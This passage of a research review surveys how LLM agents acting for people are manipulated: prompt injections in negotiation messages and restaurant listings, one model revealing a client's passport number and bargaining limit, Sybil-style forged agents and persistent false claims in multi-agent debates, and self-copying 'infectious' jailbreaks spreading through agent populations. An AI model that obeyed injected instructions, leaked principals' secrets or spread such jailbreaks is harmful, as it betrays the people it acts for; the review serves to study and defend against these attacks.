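The tournament shows which tactics people came up with, but it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) isolates the effect of individual tactics with a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. In each episode, an agent bargains for a person over a matter such as a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. The person limits what the agent may accept, specifies which terms need approval, and has private facts that the agent should not reveal. The agent breaches its duty if it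 accepts terms beyond the limit, acts without a required approval, or reveals a secret, including the limit.

The opponent is a program that makes offers by fixed rules and fills in its messages from templates. Liu wrote 252 situations and ran each with seven versions of this opponent, one of them cooperative. Four of the other six differ from the cooperative version only in what their messages say, which makes it possible to measure the effect of the wording separately from that of the offers.

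The table shows the percentage-point change from the cooperative version across 17 models. "Faithful success" means the agent reached the right outcome without a breach.

| Tactic | Episodes with a breach | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction injected into a message | +16 | −12 |
| Low opening offer and slow concessions | +6 | −7 |
| Request for private information | +4 | −3 |
| False claim that the offer is final | +3 | −9 |
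| False urgency | +1 | 0 |
| Invented legal or policy cap | 0 | +1 |

The effects of urgency and of the invented cap were too small to distinguish from chance. When the opponent falsely claimed that its offer was final, the fall in faithful success was large enough to distinguish from chance, but the rise in breaches was not.

In one episode, Gemma 4 12B supplied a passport number and home address in response to an injected request disguised as an automated compliance check. Individual models followed the injected instruction in between 5% and 57% of cases. Injection had the largest effect on average, but some other tactic had a larger effect on 9 of the 17 models.

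An agent could also lose its client money by revealing the client's limit in a single sentence. In another episode, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The agent replied that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145, and the deal closed at $145. Liu measured the general effect of this mistake with a simple rule-based agent, which on average captured 70% of the gain available above its client's limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the gain fell to zero.

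That is a worst case, because Liu designed the program to exploit any limit it learned, which Liu notes today's language models often fail to do. The case still shows that a few words can matter a lot when they contain the right information. A sender that can learn the limit by asking one question has little reason to send forty pages of market data.

The null results for urgency and authority don't rule out that pressure could work through volume. Each episode lasted at most ten turns, and Liu didn't vary message length, so a claim of urgency that had no effect here might work if an agent repeated it over fifty turns. The models were open-weight, had at most 120 billion parameters, and ran with reasoning off or set to low. Stronger models with reasoning on might resist more of the tactics, including injection.

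### Does the opening price decide the deal?

A number can influence a negotiation even if it comes with no command or secret information. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated the sale of a car on ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much it cared about each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price that either agent proposed, but was only weakly related to how much the buyer or the seller cared about price.

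The researchers interpret this as anchoring, in which agents make small adjustments to the first number instead of working out what they want. That is plausible, but they observed the opening prices rather than assigning them, so something else could have influenced both prices. For example, a buyer that knows the seller cares little about price might open lower and also bargain harder afterward. The researchers also told agents in the prompts that making a deal was important and urged them to converge, which may have strengthened the pattern. Assigning the first price at random would show how much of the link is causal.

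In related work, *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators. It reports that the models anchored at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, regardless of their bargaining power, while people adapted more smoothly to their situation.

Cosentino and colleagues also tested whether knowing the other side's priorities helps. When they gave the seller a ranked list of what the buyer wanted, the buyer's average utility rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seller's fell by 0.044, though this could be chance. When the researchers repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen3-235B, the buyer gained 0.070. The sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but they used it to accommodate the buyer and got little in return.

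In this case, extra text, all of it true and relevant, made an agent more generous to the other side, so a buyer might gain by describing its wishes in detail. But the list came from the researchers' prompt, and the seller might trust the buyer's own account less. The agents also had instructions to write only two or three sentences per turn, so the experiment couldn't show whether a longer description would have worked better than a short one.

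### A simulated market for restaurants and contractors

In a market, an agent has to choose among many senders as well as respond to each one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulation of such a market, in which each customer has a buying agent and each business has a selling agent. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A buying agent searches for businesses, writes to the ones it chooses, receives their offers and pays for one.

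A typical customer wants a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The search results show only names and descriptions, so the agent has to ask about prices and amenities. The researchers measured how well customer $i$ did from transaction $j$ as

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

$V_i$ is what the customer's request is worth to them, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and $P_j$ is the price. If the dish costs $11 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives the customer $22 − $10 = $12. A restaurant with the same dish and price but without the outdoor seating the customer required gives them −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these amounts over all customers.

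Because a bad purchase counts as a loss, a few mistakes reduce welfare a lot. Ten good purchases that each add $12 of welfare total $120. If two of the ten miss a requirement and lose $10 each, the total is 8 × $12 − 2 × $10 = $76, so a 20% error rate cuts welfare by 37%. The large percentage declines in the results don't mean that agents got most of their purchases wrong.

When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse with ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than simply picking the cheapest business with the right menu.

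### More search results, worse purchases

The researchers then increased the number of search results from 3 to as many as 100, and welfare fell for every model they tested. In the larger restaurant market, it fell least with GPT-4o, by 4.3%. It fell by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

This looks like the closest thing to flooding in these studies, but a longer list contains more choices as well as more text, and probably a lower share of suitable businesses, since a search engine usually puts the best matches first. There also wasn't much text. The paper's sample description of a restaurant is 30 words long, so 100 like it would come to about 3,000 words. Models of this kind can normally find information in much longer contexts, so length alone seems unlikely to have reduced Sonnet 4's welfare by two thirds.

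Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents shown more results start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, and that these conversations fill the context and make the first offer they receive more likely to be a poor one. However, most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew. For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, the researchers suggest instead that the longer list confused the models, so they wrote to worse candidates.

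An experiment could fairly easily separate the effect of length from that of agents' ability to choose. One group of agents could get three results followed by 3,000 words of unrelated text, and another could get 100 results that all meet the customer's needs. If the first group did badly, length would be to blame. If only agents given many unsuitable results did badly, the problem would be their ability to choose.

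A seller might exploit this weakness by listing the same restaurant under many names. If agents chose at random, a seller with one of three listings would get a third of the sales. Adding seven more would give it eight of ten listings and 80% of the sales. But the simulated businesses were independent and none created extra listings, so the experiment shows that buyers do worse with more results, not that a particular seller can gain by adding them.

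### The advantage of answering first

The order in which offers arrived had the biggest effect in the simulation. Agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times, but the smallest gap they report is 4.5 times. In that case, GPT-4.1, buying from contractors, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions.

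Order mattered much less in a list. When three identical businesses appeared together in search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, though Qwen3-4B picked the third 57% to 67% of the time. The stronger models therefore acted on an offer as soon as they had one, rather than simply preferring whatever came first in their context.

Accepting the first offer isn't a mistake if it meets the customer's needs and the later ones are no better. The researchers conclude that agents would also ignore a better offer that came late, which seems likely since some of them never waited. But the share of first offers accepted doesn't show how much customers lost. To measure that, an experimenter would have to make a later offer better by a known amount.

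Flooding puts a seller at a disadvantage in this kind of market because a language model writes one token at a time, so long messages take longer to produce. While one seller writes a thousand-token argument, a competitor may send a one-line offer and get paid. Charging for each message wouldn't reduce the advantage of speed, since the fastest seller needs to send only one. The marketplace could instead hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together. The even choices among listed businesses suggest this would help, at least with the stronger models.

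### Fake awards and fake emergencies

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a business could win customers by manipulating its description. Some descriptions claimed awards the restaurant didn't have, such as a mention in the Michelin guide, or invented 50,000 satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more contained prompt injections. The simpler one was disguised as a system instruction to always choose the business, and the stronger one described an emergency in which competitors were closed or under investigation.

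The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Persuasion (awards, popularity, fear) | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | More payments to the manipulative business | Often redirected all payments |

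Fake awards and invented popularity worked especially well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Liu found no effect of false authority, but there the term referred to an opponent's claim that a law or policy limited what it could pay, while here it refers to restaurants' claims to be good. The agents were looking for a good restaurant, so they had an obvious reason to consider an award, and they had no simple way to check whether it was real.

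The length of the descriptions could explain a little of the result. In the paper's examples, most of the manipulative descriptions are longer than the honest one because they add claims to it. An honest description padded to the same length would have been a useful control. This control probably wouldn't change the result for injection, since added words alone are unlikely to redirect every payment to one business.

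These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the vulnerable ones don't represent what companies would deploy now. But the differences between them fit more recent evidence. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and Claude agents traded the books for them after a short chat with each employee about their tastes. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Better data on this may be available soon, because Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports a comparison of five leading models. Yale's announcement names neither the models nor the winner.

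### Long messages, many offers and early arrival

A seller's agent could try to gain an advantage by writing long messages, making many offers, or getting its offer in first. These tactics need different defenses, though they are easy to confuse because all of them affect how much of the buyer's context comes from the seller and when it arrives. A limit on message length doesn't stop a seller from making offers through fifty storefronts, and neither a length limit nor a ban on duplicate listings stops a seller from winning by making the first offer.

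The studies cover them unevenly:

| Study | Length of messages | Number of offers or options | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Measured, not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Liu | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Fixed at two or three sentences | Not varied | First price measured, not assigned |
| Bansal and colleagues | Not varied | Search results varied from 3 to 100 | First, second and third offers compared |

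Even the one study that varied the number of options didn't test a single seller making many offers. A search result becomes an offer only if the buyer's agent writes to the business and gets a reply, so an agent that buys from the first acceptable seller might never see a second offer.

Only the MIT tournament left room for flooding as a deliberate strategy. Participants could give their agents any instructions, including to flood an opponent with text, and the scoring penalized extra messages but not long ones. Messages averaged about 60 tokens, which suggests that few participants, if any, tried it. Cost wasn't an obstacle, since a 1,000-token message would have cost less than a tenth of a cent at the organizers' price of $0.60 per million output tokens.

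In the other studies, agents either couldn't choose flooding or weren't encouraged to. Liu's opponent was a script, Cosentino and colleagues told their agents to be concise, and Bansal and colleagues wrote the manipulative descriptions themselves. So we don't know whether an agent trying to get the best price would discover flooding on its own.

A direct test would have a selling agent make the same series of offers in messages of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens, and compare the final prices. Some of the long messages should contain relevant facts and others only filler. The effect of length would probably vary with the buyer's model, as length bias does among models that act as judges. In a second stage, the seller could choose its own message length over many negotiations and receive its profit figures after each one. If it sent increasingly long messages to buyers that paid more in response, and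 kept messages to the rest short, that would be good evidence that agents can learn to use flooding as a strategy.

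## Many messages in a group discussion

An operator can take up more of a group discussion by running several of the agents, much as a seller could take up more of a buyer's search results by trading under several names. Developers set up these discussions so that agents will catch one another's mistakes. Experiments show that other agents' messages often change an agent's answer, but the amount of text seems to matter less than how many agents take each side and how plausible their arguments are. In one test, an attacker that wrote a tenth of the messages misled the others nearly as often as one that wrote half.

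### How agents read and revise

The most studied format is multi-agent debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three copies of the same model. Each agent first answers a question alone. In each later round, it receives the question, its own last response and the other agents' last responses, and answers again. The majority answer after the last round is the group's decision.

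In a group of $N$ agents, each one reads $N-1$ messages from others per round. If one operator controls $k$ agents, its share of those messages is

$$\frac{k}{N-1}$$

An operator who controls two of the five agents in a group writes half of what each honest agent reads from the others, and an operator who controls three writes three quarters. The honest agents can't tell that the messages have a common source unless the platform reveals it.

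Even honest debates produce a lot of text. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten agents each read shortened arguments from the nine others. With Qwen2.5-7B, a debate used 18,240 tokens per math problem, compared with 5,396 when the agents only rechecked their own work. Nearly all of the extra tokens were text the agents read rather than wrote.

### Being asked again

An agent can also change its answer in a debate just because it has to answer twice. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this with five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 exam questions on which the agents had disagreed. Each agent started from its first answer and answered again under three separate conditions.

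| What the agent saw from the others | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% |
| Their answers | 46.9% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

More than half of the changes in the second condition came from agents that had also changed their answer when asked again without seeing anything. Counting every change as persuasion would therefore greatly overstate the group's influence. The tests by Geng and colleagues lacked this baseline, which varies a lot between models. When asked again, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

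Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when asked again alone, then switched to another agent's answer after seeing the group's answers. GPT-4o did this in 29.3% of the cases where it could. Of 960 such switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

### Content, amount and the balance of opinion

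Bertalanič and Fortuna used a control in which some agents revised their answers after reading arguments about unrelated problems. This helps separate the effect of the messages' content from the effect of their amount. The table gives the accuracy of the group's final answer.

| Model and test | No messages | Unrelated arguments | Other agents' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
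| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, math | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Ministral lost 17 points on math from unrelated text alone, so extra reading can harm a small model whatever it contains. Qwen was different. Unrelated text hardly affected how much its agents agreed on math, but real messages raised the share giving the most common answer from 73.0% to 83.5%. What the messages said must have caused most of that convergence. (The match isn't exact, because the debates with unrelated text used about a quarter fewer tokens.)

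Qwen agents were only slightly more likely to adopt the previous round's most common answer when they read more messages. On math problems, 69.4% adopted it when each agent read messages from two others, and 73.4% did when each read messages from nine. On exam questions, the rate rose from 77.2% to 85.5%. These rates probably include agents that would have reached the same answer by themselves.

The balance of opinion had a much larger effect. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues always showed GPT-4o four other answers but varied how many were right. Its accuracy was 5.6% with none right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Extra agents should therefore help an operator most when they turn a minority into a majority, and much less when they add to an existing majority.

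Hao and colleagues also varied how a single other agent presented a wrong answer. The table shows how often the receiver adopted it.

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

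Adding about 130 tokens of generic text to the bare claim made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, and made almost no difference to Qwen. This nearly repeats the padding experiment on newer models, and again suggests that the effect of empty text depends on the model that receives it. A plausible argument persuaded all three models more often than the generic text did, although it was about 100 tokens longer. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates of adopting wrong answers are far higher than they would be in an ordinary debate.

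### One agent that poses as several

Instead of running several agents, an operator may be able to make one pass for several. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) adapted it to debates. Cui and Du planted an instruction in material that one of four agents read. That agent's message then looked to the others like responses from several agents that had all reached the same wrong answer. They aimed to exploit conformity by making the wrong answer seem popular.

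The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.7% on one set of math problems and from 86.7% to 46.7% on questions about logical fallacies. The agents also wrote about three times as much text, which Cui and Du attribute to honest agents repeatedly rechecking their work when they met contradictions. Reasoning models tended to rely on their own first answer and resisted better than ordinary models.

A false majority can't be the whole explanation. The paper measures a group's safety margin as the number of agents that are right minus the number that are wrong. Suppose all the honest agents start out right. With one compromised agent in four and two invented ones, the margin is

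$$e = 3 - (1 + 2) = 0$$

which is a tie. Cui and Du also tested one compromised agent in six. If the invented agents again numbered half the group, the margin was $5 - (1 + 3) = 1$, so the right answer still had more support, yet the attack remained highly damaging. The paper's explanation is that the forged responses also came with text meant to make them more credible, including claims of high confidence and special standing. The experiment doesn't show how well the same claims would have worked in a single voice.

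The large drops in accuracy have another likely cause. The compromised agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the group, so the attack removed the best contributor as well as adding false messages. Even without an attack, four copies of the weaker model did much worse than the mixed group. When all the agents ran on one model, Qwen1.5-32B, the attack lowered accuracy on the logical fallacies only from 94% to 78%. This smaller drop is probably a better estimate of the forged messages' effect. Most of the paper's other accuracy figures are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests the question sets were very small.

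### One persistent voice

In *When collaboration fails*, by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), a single agent misled the group with coherent, confident arguments for a wrong answer, without forging identities or injecting instructions. This lowered accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Letting the agent pick the best of several drafts or look up supporting material could make it more convincing, even when the material was poor. Adding more agents or more rounds did not reliably protect the group.

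*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence about how much of the discussion an attacker has to write. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and each spoke once per round. Zero, one or three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its own answer.

Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%, so tripling the attackers' messages added only about 16 points. The researchers then paired one attacker with one honest agent, so the attacker wrote half of the messages instead of a tenth. On the same questions, 45.6% of the honest agents ended with the false answer in pairs and 39.3% in groups of ten, a difference that could be due to chance.

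This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a receiver weighs claims by their share of the text. It also seems to conflict with the strong effect of majorities on GPT-4o, but the two settings differ. In a debate, every agent states its answer, so the receiver can see how many agents support each answer. In Huang and colleagues' open discussion, agents could leave the question unanswered. With three attackers present, honest agents that privately gave the true answer openly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. Nine honest agents gave little protection partly because they often failed to contradict the attacker.

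Some honest agents also began to support the attacker's false answer. An honest agent's chance of adopting that answer in a given round rose from 9% when no other honest agent held it to 66% when at least five did. Part of that rise probably comes from some questions being harder than others, since all ten agents ran on the same model and would tend to be unsure of the same facts. Still, when honest agents repeat an attacker's claim, the attacker's own messages can be a small part of the text supporting it.

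Models that answered correctly on their own could still be persuaded to change their answers. On one set of questions, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% correctly beforehand. Against three attackers, HY3 gave up 25% of its correct answers and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

### Does an agent that yields keep its earlier answer?

Huang and colleagues found that honest agents adopted a false answer in private more often than they endorsed it in public. People who go along with a group often do the reverse, agreeing in public while privately keeping their own opinion. With three attackers, the honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. An operator who read only the discussion would therefore have missed most of the false answers. In one case, an agent that had privately accepted a false birthplace for a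 painter said in the chat only that the others disagreed about it. When the researchers explicitly asked agents for their own view and not the group's, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same.

A model still writes its private answer with the attackers' messages in its context. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked at the model's internal state instead. They used questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which never appears in the discussion. Scripted agents then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome".

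The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal state into the words it is close to producing. They checked whether the original intermediate step ranked among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated one. A score of 0 means the original step ranked there no more often, and a score of 1 would mean it always did and the unrelated one never did. They ran the test with the agent's own first answer visible and then hidden.

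| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

So agents that gave in often still represented the step that leads to the right answer. Ni and Zou point out that this isn't the same as believing the right answer, because a model can work out "Spain" again from the question. An earlier attempt to detect the original answer itself failed its validation test. There is some evidence that the step remained usable, since artificially strengthening it brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated step. Strengthening the step had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

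These findings are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, because a model can give a false answer even in private while part of its computation still indicates the true one. But reading that computation doesn't yet give operators a better way to count votes. When copies of each model debated freely, a majority vote of their stated answers in the first round of revision was at least as accurate as one based on the internal readings.

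Hiding the first answer matters more for context flooding. When their first answers were hidden, Qwen3.5-4B went from rarely yielding to almost always yielding, while Llama became harder to sway. Batra and colleagues found a related effect in three other small models, which gave a response much more weight when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another agent's. Some models may therefore become much easier to sway if a long discussion pushes their own earlier answers out of context.

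Adding more scripted agents didn't always increase conformity here either. A single agent changed at most 10% of any model's answers. Three agents changed 25% of Gemma's answers, but five changed only 8%.

### Networks and repeated exposure

In a shared chatroom every agent reads every message, but in a network an agent reads only the posts of agents it follows, so the links determine how often a claim reaches it. Suppose agents B and C follow A, and D follows B and C. If A makes a claim and both B and C repost it, D reads the claim twice. If D also follows A, D reads it three times, although A wrote it only once. A denser network has more of these routes, but it also brings each agent more posts from everyone else.

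In an early study, *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered one agent's weights so that it held a false fact and tended to argue for it with invented evidence. "Flooding" in the title refers to the spread of the claim through the group, not to the length of the messages. In a shared chatroom, more of the other agents accepted the false fact as the conversation went on. Some agents stored the chat and searched it later, which let the claim influence their answers after the discussion ended. According to Zhang's slides on the study, smaller communities were more vulnerable, and the claim spread further when agents spoke in random order.

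*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested five network structures with four models and 55 policy statements, in 4,400 simulations of ten rounds each. The networks had 18 to 42 agents and came from real Twitter connections. In half of the simulations one agent argued for the statement, and in the other half a second agent argued against it. After each round, the researchers measured every other agent's agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

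The densest network had 65% of all possible links, and the others had 10% to 26%. With one persuader, 22% to 52% of agents in the dense network moved clearly toward its position, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. With two opposing persuaders, the pattern reversed. In the dense network, 49% to 68% of agents moved toward the first persuader, compared with 37% to 55% in the sparser ones.

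Dilution may explain the first result. Each agent saw a feed of limited length, and in a dense network the persuader's posts shared that space with posts from many neighbors. Dilution doesn't explain the reversal, however, and one dense network isn't enough to show that density was the cause.

The simulations also recorded how often each agent saw each persuader's posts. When two persuaders competed, each extra post that an agent saw directly was associated with a small shift toward the persuader who wrote it, of 0.0025 to 0.0069 depending on the model and side. Over ten rounds, about 50 such posts from each side added up to a shift of between 0.16 and 0.32. Reposts by other agents were usually associated with smaller shifts. With only one persuader, the number of posts an agent saw hardly predicted how far it moved, even though most agents in the sparser networks did move.

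The researchers set each agent's initial opinion by its position in the network, and agents close to the persuader started out closer to its view. Those agents probably saw more of its posts and had less room to shift their opinions, which could hide a real effect of repeated exposure. The results therefore don't show that repetition matters only when there is opposition. Assigning initial opinions at random would remove this problem.

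Much larger discussions now happen outside simulations. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and roughly 700 joined a shared effort, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. These numbers don't show what role the volume of messages played.

### How much evidence agreement contains

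When agents read one another, several matching answers may amount to little more evidence than one. Batra and colleagues measured this with the correlation $\rho$ between agents' results, which is 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together and 0 if their mistakes are independent. Three agents are then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent voters. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had first divided them, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07. Agents that reconsidered for twelve rounds without reading one another were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Debates of three rounds also ended in unanimous wrong answers more often than separate reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. An agent that later reads three matching conclusions from such a debate has three times the text but hardly any more reason to believe it.

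Groups stay more independent if their members differ. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports that adding an honest agent from another model family reduced the number of right answers lost to an adversary in every setting tested. Giving members different sources of information can help too. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), an attacker fed consistently negative social media posts to a simulated trading system. A single agent that read the posts, the news and company data together changed its view more and lost more money than a system that divided the sources among three analysts. Presumably, the analysts who didn't read social media could still report an unaffected view.

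Testing agents individually is unlikely to be enough for choosing the members of a group. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), agents that were more certain of their answers in isolation were no better at resisting other agents' influence, and small models could be as persuasive and as hard to sway as larger ones.

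## Infectious jailbreaks that copy themselves between agents

An infectious jailbreak is an input that makes an agent misbehave and also pass the input on to other agents, so its sender has to reach only one agent and can keep the message short. By contrast, an agent that accepts a false claim in a group discussion may repeat it, but usually in its own words and only if the subject comes up. Researchers first showed infectious jailbreaks working in simulations in 2024, and by 2026 they had shown the same on a widely used agent framework. However, some current models refuse to take part, and a search of one public network of agents found no clear case of sustained spread.

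### One image among paired agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images as well as text. Each kept a short history of its chats and an album of the last ten images it had seen.

In every round, the researchers randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them up. Each questioner picked an image from its album and sent it to its partner with a question. The answerer replied and added the image to its own album, replacing the oldest image if the album was full.

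The researchers then altered a single image, too slightly for people to notice. Questioners tended to pick it whatever they planned to discuss, and both agents in the chat tended to produce a harmful text the researchers had chosen when they saw it. Once an answerer had received the image, it would show it to another agent the next time it was a questioner. It didn't need to be persuaded, because sharing images was a normal part of the chat.

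The spread depends on two probabilities. $\beta$ is the chance that a questioner carrying the image passes it to an answerer that doesn't have it, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. If $c_t$ is the share of agents carrying the image in round $t$, the expected share in the next round is

$$c_{t+1} = c_t - \gamma c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,c_t(1-c_t)$$

The second term subtracts the carriers that lose the image, and the third adds new carriers. A pair can produce a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't, which has probability $c_t(1-c_t)$, and the 2 is there because each pair contains two agents. (A third probability, $\alpha$, is the chance that a carrier actually misbehaves, so the share of misbehaving agents is $\alpha c_t$.)

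While carriers are rare, almost every answerer is clean. Each carrier then produces $\beta/2$ new ones per round on average and has a chance $\gamma$ of recovering. The image therefore spreads if

$$\beta > 2\gamma$$

and the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, that is 75%. If $\gamma$ were 0.4 or more, the image would die out even if most agents had it at the start. Gu and colleagues offer this threshold as a test for defenses, but left open how to build one that meets it.

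### From one agent to a million

When agents interact in pairs, each meets only one other agent per round, so the number of infected agents can at most double. Starting from one infected agent, there can be at most $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ infected agents after 20 rounds. Reaching that number requires every infected agent to meet a clean one in every round, infection to always succeed in both directions, and no agent to recover.

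The first assumption fails under random pairing because infected agents increasingly meet one another, so about 35% of the agents would still be uninfected after 20 rounds. In *Agent Smith*, only the questioner can infect its partner, which limits growth to a factor of 1.5 per round. The table shows how many rounds the image takes to spread from one agent to half of a population of one million, based on expected values.

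| Assumptions | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Perfect doubling | 19 |
| Random pairs, infection in both directions, no recovery | 20 |
| Random pairs, only the questioner infects, no recovery | 34 |
| The same, but with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ | 54 |

For the third case, the paper's own formula gives 28 rounds. It treats time as continuous, which in effect lets new carriers infect others before the round ends. Whether time is continuous or divided into rounds, growth is exponential at first, so a much larger population takes only slightly longer. By the same formula, a billion agents need 14 more rounds than a million.

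In the million-agent simulation, the image reached nearly every agent in 27 to 31 rounds. According to the experiments section, the researchers started this run by giving the image to 1,024 agents to save computing time, although the paper's opening figure describes it as starting from one. Spreading from one agent to 1,024 would have taken at least another 17 rounds. The 256-agent simulations did start from one agent. In the simpler version of the chat, 14% of agents were misbehaving in round 8 and 91% in round 16. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round without any copying would have reached only 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds.

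When Gu and colleagues cut the album from ten images to two, the image spread more slowly, but over 90% of agents were misbehaving by round 24. The equation suggests a lower figure. An agent answers in half of the rounds, so an album of two should lose the image after about four rounds. This makes $\gamma$ roughly 0.25 and caps the infected share at 50%, even if infection never fails. Carriers probably kept receiving fresh copies, which made recovery rarer as the image spread. The equation misses this effect because it holds $\gamma$ fixed.

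It also assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites older work on computer viruses in scale-free networks, where a few members have very many connections and the threshold for spread falls toward zero. A defense that works when agents are paired at random might therefore fail in a network with a few highly connected agents.

### Instructions that ask to be copied

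Gu and colleagues also tried a text message that told agents to spread harmful content, and it infected none of them. Lee and Tiwari (2024) had more success with text in *Prompt Infection*, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

An ordinary injected instruction affects only the agent that reads it, unless that agent happens to repeat it in its output or other agents can read the original. A self-copying injection also tells the agent to include the injected text in whatever it sends next, so the next agent receives the same instruction.

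Self-copying injections succeeded 13.92% more often than ordinary ones with GPT-4o, and 209% more often (about three times as often) with GPT-3.5. These are relative differences, so they don't show how many attacks succeeded. Self-copying injections did not have this advantage in data theft. The difference was clearest in systems where each agent saw only its neighbor's messages. In those systems, ordinary injections stalled after two agents.

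Lee and Tiwari also spread infections through simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. These agents scored their memories by importance, so injected text with a high score was more likely to reappear in later conversations.

Influence can also spread without any text being copied. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent toward a concept by prompting it with tokens that had no apparent connection to that concept. The bias reached all six agents in the network and persisted, but it weakened as it spread, whereas an exact copy does not.

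### A worm on OpenClaw

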